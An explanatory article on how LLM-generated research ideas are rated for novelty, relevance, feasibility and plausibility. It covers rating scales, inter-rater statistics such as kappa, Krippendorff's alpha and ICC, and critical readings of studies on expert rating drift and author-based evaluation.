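# How the Quality of LLM-Generated Ideas Is Judged: Novelty, Relevance, Feasibility and Plausibility

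## What the criteria mean and how ratings are scored

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write hundreds of research hypotheses, project plans and product concepts. Trying out even one may take months of work, so somebody has to decide beforehand which are worth trying. An idea here is a proposal that nobody has carried out yet, and judging ideas usually means scoring them on a few named qualities, or criteria.

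Four criteria come up most often. Novelty is how far an idea differs from what already exists. Relevance is how well it fits the problem, topic or person it is for. Feasibility is whether someone could carry it out or test it with the means available. Plausibility is how likely its central claim seems to be true before it is tested.

The scores can come from human experts, other language models, or a calculation, such as how much an idea's wording differs from that of earlier papers. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) surveys all three methods and finds none satisfactory alone, because experts are insightful but too slow and expensive to use at scale, calculations are efficient but crude, and language models are a compromise with their own biases.

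### One idea, four scores

Suppose a hospital asks an LLM how to reduce falls among elderly patients at night, and the model returns this hypothesis (an invented one):

> Replacing the white corridor lights with dim red ones after 10 p.m. will cut night-time falls by a third, because red light disturbs sleep less and patients who sleep better are steadier when they get up.

A rater now scores it from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

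To score novelty, the rater looks for earlier work. Suppose they find trials of dimmed ward lighting but none that used red lamps to prevent falls. They would give the idea a 6. If they found a published proposal for the same lamps, they would lower the novelty score to 1 and leave the other three scores unchanged.

The hypothesis gets a 9 for relevance because the hospital asked about elderly patients falling at night, which the hypothesis addresses. The same hypothesis would deserve a 2 if the hospital had asked about falls in the shower.

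The idea gets an 8 for feasibility because lamps are cheap and wards already record falls. The only difficulty is that falls are rare, so a trial would need many wards or many months.

Plausibility gets a 3. The explanation works only if red light improves sleep and better sleep makes legs steadier. Dim light also makes it harder to see a chair in the way, and a one-third reduction would be a large effect for a lamp.

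The average of the four scores is 6.5, which is almost useless for deciding whether to pursue the idea, because that decision depends on the separate scores. A funder looking for inexpensive long shots might want this idea because it is easy to test and, though probably false, would be valuable if true. A manager who has to buy lamps this year should not act on it.

Some studies separate the criteria less sharply. Shahhosseini and colleagues define novelty as departure from existing knowledge and summarize feasibility as "can this be done?", but they group correctness, plausibility, feasibility and usefulness as the "value" half of creativity. When an idea is a method rather than a claim about the world, raters often score its expected effectiveness (how well they predict it would work) instead of its plausibility.

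### Judging without results

A reviewer of a finished paper on the red lamps could compare the number of falls before and after, check the statistics, and ask whether the wards were comparable. Someone rating the idea has none of this evidence. The rater can still check novelty and relevance, at least in principle, because the earlier papers and the hospital's request already exist, but can only predict feasibility and plausibility.

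Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *IdeaScientist* that before anyone runs an experiment, evaluators have to substitute something observable for scientific value, and that different substitutes "answer different questions". A problem also has many reasonable solutions, none of them uniquely correct. This leaves evaluators with many choices, as the paper's own evaluation of machine-written proposals shows. Liu, Tao and colleagues score novelty three times: against all the literature in their database, against the literature before a cut-off date, and against work on the same kind of problem. They score relevance separately, as one of six aspects of quality. When they turn human papers into reference proposals for comparison, they remove every measured outcome, because a proposal that already includes its results is a different kind of document.

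Carrying out an idea would reveal more about its quality, but it is expensive. As Liu and colleagues point out, the outcome also depends on the skill of whoever does the work, so a good idea can look bad if it is carried out poorly.

Research funders have faced this problem for decades, because a grant application is also a proposal without results. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). They cite an earlier literature review that described peer review as "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". The Norwegian funders had matched specialists or panels to the applications, so there is little reason to expect better forecasts from people or models that score LLM-generated ideas in a few minutes each.

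### What a score stands for

Most studies ask raters for one number per criterion, which papers often loosely call a Likert scale. Strictly, a Likert scale consists of several statements about one quality, such as "I have not met this idea before" and "This idea would surprise a specialist". The rater marks each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the score is the sum. Using several statements is safer than using one because a single misread word affects the score less.

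Cronbach's alpha, the usual check that a questionnaire's items belong together, can be misleading. It rises when answers to the items go up and down together, but also when there are simply more items. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) calculates alpha for a questionnaire in which half the items measure one thing and half measure something unrelated. Alpha is 0.35 with four items and 0.80 with twenty items of the same kind, a value that many researchers would accept without comment. A long novelty questionnaire could therefore reach 0.80 even if half its items measured writing style.

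An interval scale has equal steps, as with degrees of temperature. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the scores, so a 9 for novelty is higher than a 7, but the step from 7 to 9 may not be as big as the step from 3 to 5. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, hold that a mean of ordinal scores is not meaningful and recommend reporting the median or the most frequent score.

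When scores are ordinal, which idea has the higher mean can depend on the numbers chosen for the categories. Suppose one idea gets 5 and 5 from two raters, and another gets 2 and 9. The second has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. But if only the order counts, the top category could just as well be numbered 7 instead of 9, and the second idea's mean would then be 4.5, lower than the first's. Researchers average such scores all the time (Geijer and colleagues themselves list the intraclass correlation, which works with means, among the methods for ordinal scores). This is probably harmless when two groups of ideas differ a lot, but it could matter when they differ by only a third of a point.

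An anchored scale ties scores to written descriptions. For novelty, 1 might mean "the same proposal is already in print", 5 "a known method in a new setting", and 10 "no earlier work resembles it". Raters can disagree because they judge the idea differently or because they interpret the scale differently, and anchors reduce only the second kind of disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured review forms to raise agreement among grant reviewers only incrementally.

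The scoring described so far is pointwise, meaning that the rater scores one idea at a time. In pairwise judging, the rater sees two ideas and picks the better one. A generous rater and a strict rater may then give identical answers, because neither has to assign a score. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe Chain of Ideas, an idea-generation system whose developers set up an "idea arena" of pairwise contests to stop a model's standards from drifting between judgments. Comparing every pair takes much more work as the number of ideas grows, since three ideas make three pairs and a hundred make 4,950, although a tournament can skip most of them. Pairwise judging also identifies only the best idea in the group, which may still be poor.

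### Turning agreement into a number

Suppose two raters score three ideas for novelty from 1 to 10. Rater A gives 3, 5 and 7, and rater B gives 5, 7 and 9. Depending on which common statistic is used, their agreement can be anywhere from zero to perfect, because the statistics measure different kinds of agreement.

Percent agreement, the share of ideas to which both raters gave the same score, is zero here. But the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, because B's scores rise in step with A's.

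Percent agreement has another weakness, which is that raters sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters can agree on most ideas and still have a low kappa, which Geijer and colleagues call the kappa paradox. For example, two raters might sort 100 ideas into "novel" and "not novel" and agree on 90, half of them novel and half not, while each calls five more ideas novel that the other rejects. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. If novel ideas are rare, the raters might again agree on 90, but with all 90 "not novel", and again each calls five ideas novel that the other rejects. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, and kappa is −0.05. The low value reflects the fact that the raters never agreed on which idea was novel. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates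 chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the same data, a high value that is misleading for anyone trying to find the novel ideas.

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so a 5 against a 7 is as bad as a 1 against a 10. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more, often by the square of the gap. A and B differ by 2 points on every idea, so their squared gap is always 4. Pairing every score from A with every score from B, regardless of the idea, gives an average squared gap of 9.33. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4/9.33, or 0.57. It would be only 0.18 if the penalty were the unsquared gap, so a paper that reports a weighted kappa needs to state which weights it used.

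Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, follows similar reasoning. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the formula, with a different measure of distance for each type of scale. If the scores of A and B are treated as interval data, the squared gap between them is 4 and the average squared gap between any two of the six scores is 8.8, so alpha is 1 − 4/8.8, or 0.55. Alpha works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings, which is important when each expert reads only a few of the ideas. By the usual convention, values of 0.80 or above are satisfactory and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative conclusions.

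The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead splits each score into parts. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes a model in which a score is the sum of the overall mean, the idea's difference from that mean, the rater's leniency, and noise. For the scores of A and B, the overall mean is 6, and the ideas differ from it by −2, 0 and +2. A scores one point low and B one point high. These parts account for the scores exactly, so the noise is zero. The variance between ideas is 4 and between raters is 2.

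There are then two ICCs to choose from:

consistency ICC = ideas / (ideas + noise) = 4 / (4 + 0) = 1

absolute-agreement ICC = ideas / (ideas + raters + noise) = 4 / (4 + 2 + 0) = 0.67

The two differ only because B is more lenient. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, because a difference means that some raters score systematically higher than others.

Which ICC to use depends on whether every rater scores every idea. If both raters score every idea and the aim is a ranking, a difference in leniency does no harm, and the consistency ICC is the right one. But suppose the organizers save time by sending the second idea only to B and the third only to A. Both ideas get a 7, although both raters would have scored the third higher if they had rated both. When different people score different ideas, differences in leniency add error to the scores, and only the absolute-agreement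 ICC includes that error.

The ICC also depends on the ideas. Keep B exactly two points above A, but let the ideas lie closer together:

| Statistic | A: 3, 5, 7 and B: 5, 7, 9 | A: 4, 5, 6 and B: 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted kappa (squared gaps) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.55 | 0 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 1 |
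| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Average distance from the idea's mean score | 1 point | 1 point |

The raters behave identically in both columns, but the absolute-agreement ICC halves and alpha falls to the level of chance. Hesselberg and colleagues chose the measure in the last row as their main one partly to avoid this effect, since it is expressed in points on the rating scale. The effect matters for LLM-generated ideas because, as Shahhosseini and colleagues note, a model's ideas can each be novel and still cluster in one area. A low coefficient may then reflect the similarity of the ideas as much as the quality of the raters.

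Verbal labels for these coefficients call for some caution because they depend on which coefficient is used. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies a widely used guideline in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. By that guideline, the reliability of raters A and B is excellent or moderate depending on the ICC chosen, and by the convention for Krippendorff's alpha it is too low even for tentative conclusions. Studies do not always report which ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, found that 18 of 29 studies relied on plain correlations, which ignore leniency, and that none of the studies using an ICC stated the version.

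### Adding raters

One remedy for noisy ratings is to average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain. If r is the reliability of a single rater (an ICC, for example), the reliability of the average of k raters is

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.20, averaging the scores of two raters gives a reliability of 0.33, averaging four gives 0.50, and averaging twelve gives 0.75. The first few extra raters help most.

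In grant review, Hesselberg and colleagues found single-reviewer ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. To reach 0.75, the funder with the highest ICC would need 8 reviewers per application and the one with the lowest would need 14. The applications had an average of between 3.5 and 4.7 reviewers.

The formula assumes that the new raters are as accurate as the old ones and that each rater's mistakes are independent of the others'. Ellis gives the example of parents rating their own child, where it is pointless to calculate the effect of adding raters because there are no more parents to add. Shared mistakes are a more serious problem when rating ideas, because if every rater in a field overlooks the same old paper, they will all agree that the idea is new, however many of them there are.

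Hesselberg and colleagues describe the noise that averaging reduces with three terms borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Level noise is a rater's overall leniency. Pattern noise is a rater's particular taste, such as harshness toward one kind of proposal. Occasion noise is the difference between a rater's scores for the same idea on two different days, and test-retest reliability measures how small that difference is. In the Norwegian data, removing eccentric reviewers would have changed little, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far scores strayed from an application's mean. The applications themselves accounted for 24.1%, and more than half of the variation had no identified source.

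### Repeatable scores and correct scores

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether the scores repeat when another rater, or the same rater on another day, scores the same ideas. Validity is whether the scores measure what their names say they measure. Hesselberg and colleagues compare an unreliable review to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C moments apart. A thermometer whose readings agree to a tenth of a degree can still be two degrees off, and consistent scores can likewise be invalid.

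When people rate ideas, the more likely failure is measuring the wrong quality. If raters unknowingly give higher novelty scores to well-written ideas, they may agree closely and produce a high ICC, even though their scores reflect the quality of the writing. A halo effect, in which a general liking for an idea influences every score, similarly distorts all four criteria. Agreement statistics cannot detect either problem because they only compare raters with one another. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that reviewers who agree very closely may be too alike to catch what the others miss, so some disagreement may even be a good sign.

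Reliability still limits validity. Ellis gives the standard formula, in which the observed correlation between ratings and an outcome equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the ratings' reliability and the outcome measure's reliability. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.20, the observed correlation would be only 0.45 even with a perfectly reliable outcome measure and a true correlation of 1.

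Low reliability limits how well ratings can predict an outcome, but raising reliability may barely improve prediction, as hiring data illustrate. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants*, a study of applicants for school jobs, compares one, two and three raters per school. For internal applicants, reliability rises from 0.51 to 0.67 to 0.76, as Spearman–Brown predicts. The correlation between the ratings and a later measure of performance rises only from 0.17 to 0.19 to 0.20, and would be 0.23 with no rating error. This gain is small because the raters were mostly agreeing about something other than later performance.

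Geijer and colleagues note that testing validity requires an external standard, which subjective ratings often lack. For ideas, the standard differs by criterion. A novelty score can be checked against earlier papers, if someone finds the right ones. Trying to carry out the idea tests its feasibility score, and the results test its plausibility score. The natural standard for relevance is the judgment of whoever asked for the idea, which is the hospital in the red lamps example.

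## Two older ways of rating ideas, and scientists who rated the same idea twice

Studies of LLM-generated ideas borrow from two older ways of rating ideas. Psychologists and management researchers developed both while studying whether a working condition or a brainstorming method makes people more inventive. One relies on agreement among experts who are given no instructions on what to look for. The other gives raters a written definition of every criterion and a description of every score.

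### Experts without definitions

The psychologist Teresa Amabile began developing the consensual assessment technique in the late 1970s. In *Consensual Assessment*, Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) count a product as creative if judges who know that kind of work independently agree that it is. Most adults and even children can judge paper collages, but far fewer people can judge work in physics or computer programming.

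The researcher collects the products of one task, such as poems on a set theme, and gives them to several judges. Each judge works alone and sees the poems in a different random order. The researcher doesn't train the judges or define creativity for them. They rate the poems relative to one another, because nearly all poems by ordinary participants would get the lowest score if compared with the best poetry ever written. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and, where it applies, beauty, so the researcher can check whether they called products creative simply because they were well made.

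The best argument for leaving out definitions is that judges trained to apply one may agree only because of the training. Judges who agree without such training are responding to something in the poems, or at least to a taste that people in the field share. Hennessey and colleagues add that judging without definitions is closer to how creative work is assessed in the real world.

Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, counts 125 judges and 423 students in Amabile's studies over five years, with high agreement among the judges throughout. In one of these studies, agreement on ratings of children's collages was 0.88 among art teachers and 0.73 among psychologists (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019, *A scattered CAT*).

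Such reliability figures usually describe a whole panel, and they rise with the number of judges. Cseh and Jeffries cite a study of over 200 poems in which 106 college students reached 0.94 and ten expert poets reached only 0.83. When the researchers cut the student panel to ten, its figure fell to 0.53. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the two ten-person panels gives a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet and 0.10 for a single student. The panel of poets does well mainly because it has ten members, since one poet is not much more reliable than one of the Norwegian grant reviewers, whose figures ranged from 0.18 to 0.29.

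The technique suits a researcher who wants to know which of two groups wrote the more creative poems. It is less useful to a laboratory choosing its next project. As with pairwise judging, the top-rated idea may still be poor, and nobody can compare its score with one from another batch. A single creativity score also doesn't show whether the idea is cheap to test.

Researchers do not always follow the procedure, either. Cseh and Jeffries found panels ranging from two to 134 judges, and at least one study in which the judges trained together and discussed the task before rating.

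### Eight scales with written anchors

In *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas*, Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006) reviewed 90 studies of creativity and idea generation and found that researchers used the same words for different things. Some called an idea creative if it was novel, and others only if it was also applicable, effective and implementable. Researchers also differed on whether "quality" included novelty. Two studies could therefore agree about every idea but still reach opposite conclusions about creative ideas because they defined the terms differently.

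To remedy this, they split the judgment into four dimensions (novelty, workability, relevance and specificity), each with two sub-dimensions, and gave every score a written anchor. Workability is roughly what other studies call feasibility. The table lists the version of the eight scales that Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used for research ideas in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*.

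| Dimension | Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Originality (1–4) | Whether the idea is rare and also ingenious, imaginative or surprising |
| Novelty | Paradigm relatedness (1–4) | How far it changes a field's basic concepts and methods |
| Workability | Acceptability (1–4) | Whether it is socially, legally and politically acceptable |
| Workability | Implementability (1–4) | How easily and cheaply someone could carry it out |
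| Relevance | Applicability (1–4) | Whether it clearly applies to the stated problem |
| Relevance | Effectiveness (1–4) | Whether it would solve that problem |
| Specificity | Implicational explicitness (1–3) | Whether it clearly links the action to the expected result |
| Specificity | Clarity (1–3) | Whether the grammar and wording are clear |

The anchors separate some judgments that raters might otherwise mix. The top score for effectiveness is "If you could do it, it would solve the main problem", so practical obstacles don't count against an idea there. They count under implementability, where the lowest score is "Totally infeasible to implement or extremely financially nonviable". A rater can therefore give a powerful but impossible idea a 4 for effectiveness and a 1 for implementability. The originality scale combines two judgments, because a 4 requires an idea to be both previously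 unexpressed and ingenious, imaginative or surprising, so a dull proposal that nobody has made before has no obvious place on it.

Relevance is also broader here than in everyday use, because it averages applicability and effectiveness. The red lamps from the earlier example would get a 4 for applicability, since the hospital asked about falls, but perhaps a 2 for effectiveness ("It probably will not work"). Their relevance score of 3 would hide that difference. There is also no separate scale for plausibility. Dean and colleagues developed their anchors with ideas for restaurants and tourism, where ideas are actions. A hypothesis about why elderly patients fall is an explanation, so a rater would have to stretch the effectiveness scale to cover it.

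Dean and colleagues tested their grouping with a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which scales should reflect the same underlying quality and then checks whether the ratings fit. The scales within each dimension had high loadings, meaning that their scores closely followed the dimension they shared, and the four dimensions remained distinct from one another. Agreement between raters was also high, even across different raters, problems, and ideas from both manual methods and group brainstorming software. The scales had already gone through rounds of revision in use, so a newcomer using them in another field may not get results as good.

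Defined scales make it easier to see what raters disagree about. If one expert gives an idea a 3 for creativity and another gives it an 8, the first may have found it stale or the second may have overlooked its cost, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Chan and Schunn, in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, make a similar case for rating how useful an idea would be separately from how easy it is to carry out. They note that researchers have measured the "appropriateness" of ideas in ways as different as elegance, usefulness and feasibility.

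Splitting up the judgment does not settle what counts as novel. In *How Should We Measure Creativity in Design Studies?*, Miller, Hunter and colleagues (2020) scored 932 student sketches of milk frothers in two ways. Raters judged how original and surprising each sketch was, and a separate method counted each sketch's features and gave high scores to features that few other sketches had. The two methods gave similar results for quality, but their novelty scores were negatively related. One possible reason is that a hand crank may be rare among a class's sketches but still look old-fashioned to anyone who knows kitchen equipment.

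### Sixty-three scientists, two surveys

Zhang and colleagues recruited 63 active researchers from six departments at Duke University, 21 of them faculty and the rest postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and research staff. For each participant, GPT-4o wrote 100 ideas by combining a recent paper by the participant (or, for junior researchers, by their supervisor) with a highly cited paper from the same or another department. An LLM evaluator then picked six of these ideas for the participant to rate.

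Zhang and colleagues took a seventh, human-written idea from somebody else's published paper in a closely related area. They had a model summarize it in the same template as the AI-generated ideas so that the style would not give it away. In a second survey, typically about three weeks later, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and, without warning, the same human-written one. Because this control idea had not changed, any change in its score had to come from the rater.

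Participants scored every idea on the eight scales and gave it an overall quality score from 0 (poor) to 10 (great). Sixty-three people rated seven ideas on these nine scales in each of two surveys, producing 7,938 ratings. The eight scales follow Dean's approach, and the overall score resembles Amabile's because it had no detailed anchors. Comparing the two kinds of score therefore also shows whether written anchors help people give the same idea similar scores both times, though this was not the study's aim.

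They apparently did not. The ICC for the overall score of the control idea was 0.586, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. For the eight scales, Zhang and colleagues used kappa weighted by the squared gaps between ratings, which behaves much like an absolute-agreement ICC. The table gives these values and two sets of weights that become relevant later.

| Scale | Test-retest kappa | Weight in scientists' overall scores | Weight in the first LLM evaluator |
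|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Paradigm relatedness | 0.56 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Acceptability | 0.63 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.05 |
| Implementability | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Applicability | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Effectiveness | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Implicational explicitness | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Clarity | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Only originality and acceptability had values above the overall score's 0.586, and only slightly. This is not quite a fair test of Dean and colleagues' scales, because Zhang and colleagues had a language model write new, scientific examples for each anchor, and some are extreme. The example for the lowest implementability score is a particle accelerator the size of the solar system, and the one for the lowest acceptability score is falsifying data. Real proposals are rarely that extreme, so the scores probably clustered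 near the top of the scale, which lowers kappa.

The same effect may explain the kappa of 0.28 for clarity, since a single model had summarized all the control ideas in one format. That value is also very uncertain (its interval is 0.02 to 0.54) because there were only 63 pairs of scores.

The ICC of 0.586, on the other hand, may overstate how reliably the scientists judged the ideas. Each scientist rated only one control idea twice, so a habit of scoring everything high or low counts toward reliability. If each scientist had a favorite number and gave it to every idea, the ICC would be close to 1 even though the scores didn't depend on the ideas. A better test would have each scientist rate several ideas twice and check whether they rank them in the same order both times.

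How much can one person's score change by chance? Zhang and colleagues estimate the typical error in a single overall score, called the standard error of measurement, at 1.585 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error of a change is √2 times as large. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that covers 95% of chance changes:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

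A scientist may rate the same idea 4 in March and 8 in April without having changed their mind about it. A preference of a point or two from a single expert is therefore not enough reason to reject one idea in favor of another.

### Drift or noise

There is only weak evidence that the ratings moved in a consistent direction, such as toward leniency, although the paper's title, which says that scientific judgment drifts, suggests they did. The control idea's overall score rose by an average of 0.44 points in the second survey, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 and the P value is 0.121. With no real shift, an average change at least this large would appear in about one study in eight. None of the eight scales shifted significantly either.

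The average change is uncertain because individual changes varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The study would have needed about 200 scientists to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average change of 0.44 points.

A few participants also strongly influenced the result. Removing one outlier lowers the average shift from 0.44 to 0.31 and raises the ICC from 0.586 to 0.671, which implies that this participant had raised the control idea's score by about nine points. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for removing outliers. The shift stayed positive under all of them but was significant under only one, which removed three participants (P = 0.036).

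The study shows convincingly that the same scientist often scores the same idea differently a few weeks later, but not that scientists as a group became more generous. Some scientists may really have raised their standards and others lowered them, but with only two ratings per scientist, such changes can't be distinguished from noise. A third survey could help, because a scientist with a new standard would keep to it, while a chance high score would tend to be followed by a lower one.

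Attempts to explain the changes add no support for drift. None of these factors significantly predicted the control idea's score: its position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the number of days between surveys, the time of day, or the participant's seniority. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have become familiar with the scales, or that AI-generated ideas may have changed what they compared the control with, but the study's design cannot properly test either explanation.

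### What the overall score rewards

People are often poor at explaining how they reach a judgment, so Zhang and colleagues inferred the importance of each criterion from the scores themselves. They fitted a regression, which in words is

overall score = baseline + rater's leniency + survey effect + sum of (weight × scale score) + sum of (change in weight × scale score, second survey only) + noise

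They first standardized the scale scores so that the weights would be comparable. The weight of 0.55 for applicability means that an idea rated one standard deviation higher than another in applicability, and equal on the other seven scales, should score 0.55 points higher overall.

Clarity had almost as much weight in an idea's overall score as applicability, and more than originality. This complicates judging LLM-generated ideas, because clarity is the quality language models produce most easily. Whether an idea would overturn a field's usual methods (paradigm relatedness) made almost no difference to the overall score once the other scales were taken into account.

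These weights describe a pattern in the scores, not necessarily how the scientists reasoned. All nine scores for an idea came from the same person at the same sitting. Someone who liked an idea may have been more willing to call it clear. This halo effect would give clarity a large weight even if clarity had not influenced anyone's opinion of the idea.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weights stayed stable while the scores drifted. But the smallest P value for a change in any weight was 0.071, after correction for testing eight scales, and the P value for the shift in the control idea's score was 0.121, uncorrected. Neither is significant, and the evidence for changing weights is, if anything, stronger. It seems more consistent to say that the study established neither that the scores shifted nor that the weights did.

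Weights that stay stable for a few weeks may still not apply to another kind of idea. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) used similar regressions with 121 people who rated both unusual uses for everyday objects and real suggestions for urban planning. Novelty contributed more to the creativity scores of the unusual uses, and usefulness more to those of the planning ideas. This contrast was strongest among the most open and intellectually curious raters. How much each criterion contributes to an overall score therefore depends on the task and the rater, and an evaluator tuned to one group's scores may not match another's.

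### The gain that disappeared

Developers of idea-generating systems often collect expert ratings, tune the system to match them, and report an improvement if the next ratings are higher. Zhang and colleagues did the same but used the control idea as a check.

Their first LLM evaluator gave half its weight to the two novelty scales, although paradigm relatedness mattered little to the scientists. They tuned it in two steps using faculty ratings from the first survey. First, they fitted a line for each scale to convert the model's scores into human ones, which corrects a consistent error such as always scoring originality half a point too high. Then they predicted the overall score from the eight converted scores using ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise in the data. On ideas held back from the fitting, the tuned evaluator's error was 1.86, compared with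 15.35 for one that weighted all scales equally.

The tuned evaluator then chose six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100. The scientists scored this second set 0.29 points higher on average than the first. Without a control idea, the evaluator would have seemed modestly successful.

To correct for drift, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each scientist's change on the control idea from their change on the AI-generated ideas. Suppose a scientist's average score for the AI-generated ideas rises from 5.0 to 5.5, while their score for the unchanged control idea rises from 6 to 7. The corrected gain is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Across all participants, the corrected gain was −0.156, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45 (P = 0.611).

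It is safer to conclude that we can't tell from this whether tuning helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was transient, but the interval includes the original gain of 0.29, and gains 50% larger, as well as zero. The correction removes a possible bias but adds a lot of noise, because it subtracts the change in a single score, and such changes had a standard deviation of more than two points. The average amount subtracted was 0.44, the same shift that was not itself significant.

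The AI-generated ideas offer another check on whether the scientists had become more lenient, because on average 2.78 of the six ideas in the second survey had also been in the first. For ideas that appeared in only one survey, the uncorrected gain was 0.57 points. If about 46% of the ideas were repeats and the overall gain was 0.29 points, the other 54% would account for all of it (0.54 × 0.57 = 0.31), so ratings of the repeated ideas must have hardly changed on average. This calculation is rough, but a general rise in leniency should have raised those ratings too. The control's rise may have been due to chance or something peculiar to the control. In either case, subtracting it from the gain for the AI-generated ideas would hide a real improvement.

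Even the 0.57-point gain does not prove that tuning works. The scientists may have scored fresh ideas differently for reasons unrelated to tuning, and after the same correction this gain also shrank, to 0.12 points (P = 0.703). The study lacked a comparison group whose second set of ideas came from the untuned evaluator. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for future work, including a group that gets ideas from an evaluator tuned in the wrong direction. They also recommend repeating more than one idea per person, which they avoided because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

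## Relevance to a paper, a researcher or a customer

Raters judge an idea's relevance to a particular target, which for the red lamps was the hospital's question about falls at night. In studies of LLM-generated ideas, the target is usually a paper the model has read, a researcher who might take up the idea, or a customer who might buy the product. Each target calls for different raters and a different question, so a high relevance score in one study may mean little in another.

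### Asking a paper's authors

In *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) had language models read computer science papers and propose follow-up research. They first removed any discussion of future work from the papers so that the models could not copy it. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each generated five ideas for each of 46 papers, 460 in total. The researchers then asked the papers' authors to rate the ideas, since few other people know both the paper and the work around it well enough.

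The authors answered three questions about each idea. Relevance was a yes-or-no question about whether the idea fit the paper's topic. Dean and colleagues' definition of relevance also includes whether the idea would work. Feasibility was also a yes-or-no question, but it was combined with factual correctness and whether the idea was too vague to act on. They rated novelty on five levels.

The authors called 93% of GPT-4's ideas relevant and 97% feasible, compared with 77% and 83% for Claude 2. GPT-4's novelty ratings were much more spread out:

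| Level | Description on the form, in short | GPT-4's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Not novel | Generic, or already exists | 7.8% |
| Slightly novel | Somewhat generic | 13.9% |
| Moderately novel | Promising, but many researchers have explored it | 42.6% |
| Very novel | A good direction that only a few have pursued | 28.7% |
| Extremely novel | Highly innovative and, to the rater's knowledge, unexplored | 7.0% |

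"Moderately novel" sounds like mild praise, but by its description it covers ideas that many people have already worked on. Adding the three lower levels, the authors considered 64% of GPT-4's ideas generic, existing or well explored. (Claude 2's published shares add up to 110%. The last one, 16.52% for "extremely novel", repeats an earlier figure and should probably be about 6%.)

Two coauthors of the same paper rated about a fifth of the ideas, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.83. That is very high, given that when the Duke scientists rated the same idea twice, they agreed with themselves at only 0.42 on whether it applied to the problem. But coauthors have read much of the same literature, so another specialist might well have disagreed with both. Kumar and colleagues also report one kappa for three different questions, without explaining how they combined them.

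The 17-point gap in relevance between the two models could be due to chance, because the authors may have answered the relevance and feasibility questions for only 30 ideas per model. None of the four percentages for these questions corresponds to a whole number of ideas out of the 230 per model, but all four are very close to a whole number out of 30 (28 and 23 for relevance).

### Matching the authors' own plans

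Finding authors and persuading them to rate ideas takes time, so Kumar and colleagues also devised an automatic measure, the Idea Alignment Score. It treats the future-work section they had removed as a list of good ideas and measures how much of it the model recovers. GPT-3.5 compares each generated idea with the authors' list and returns a number from 0 (not on the list) to 1 (fully on it). Then

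paper's score = sum of these numbers / number of ideas the authors listed

and the score for a field is the average over its papers.

Suppose the hospital has tried the red lamps and published a paper. Its future-work section lists two ideas, which are to repeat the trial in nursing homes and to measure how well the patients sleep. A model that has not seen this section proposes three:

- a trial in nursing homes (match 0.9)
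- wristbands that record patients' sleep (match 0.7)
- a check on whether nurses misread medicine labels under red light (match 0)

The paper's score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.8. If the only other paper in the field scores 0.4, the field's score is 0.6.

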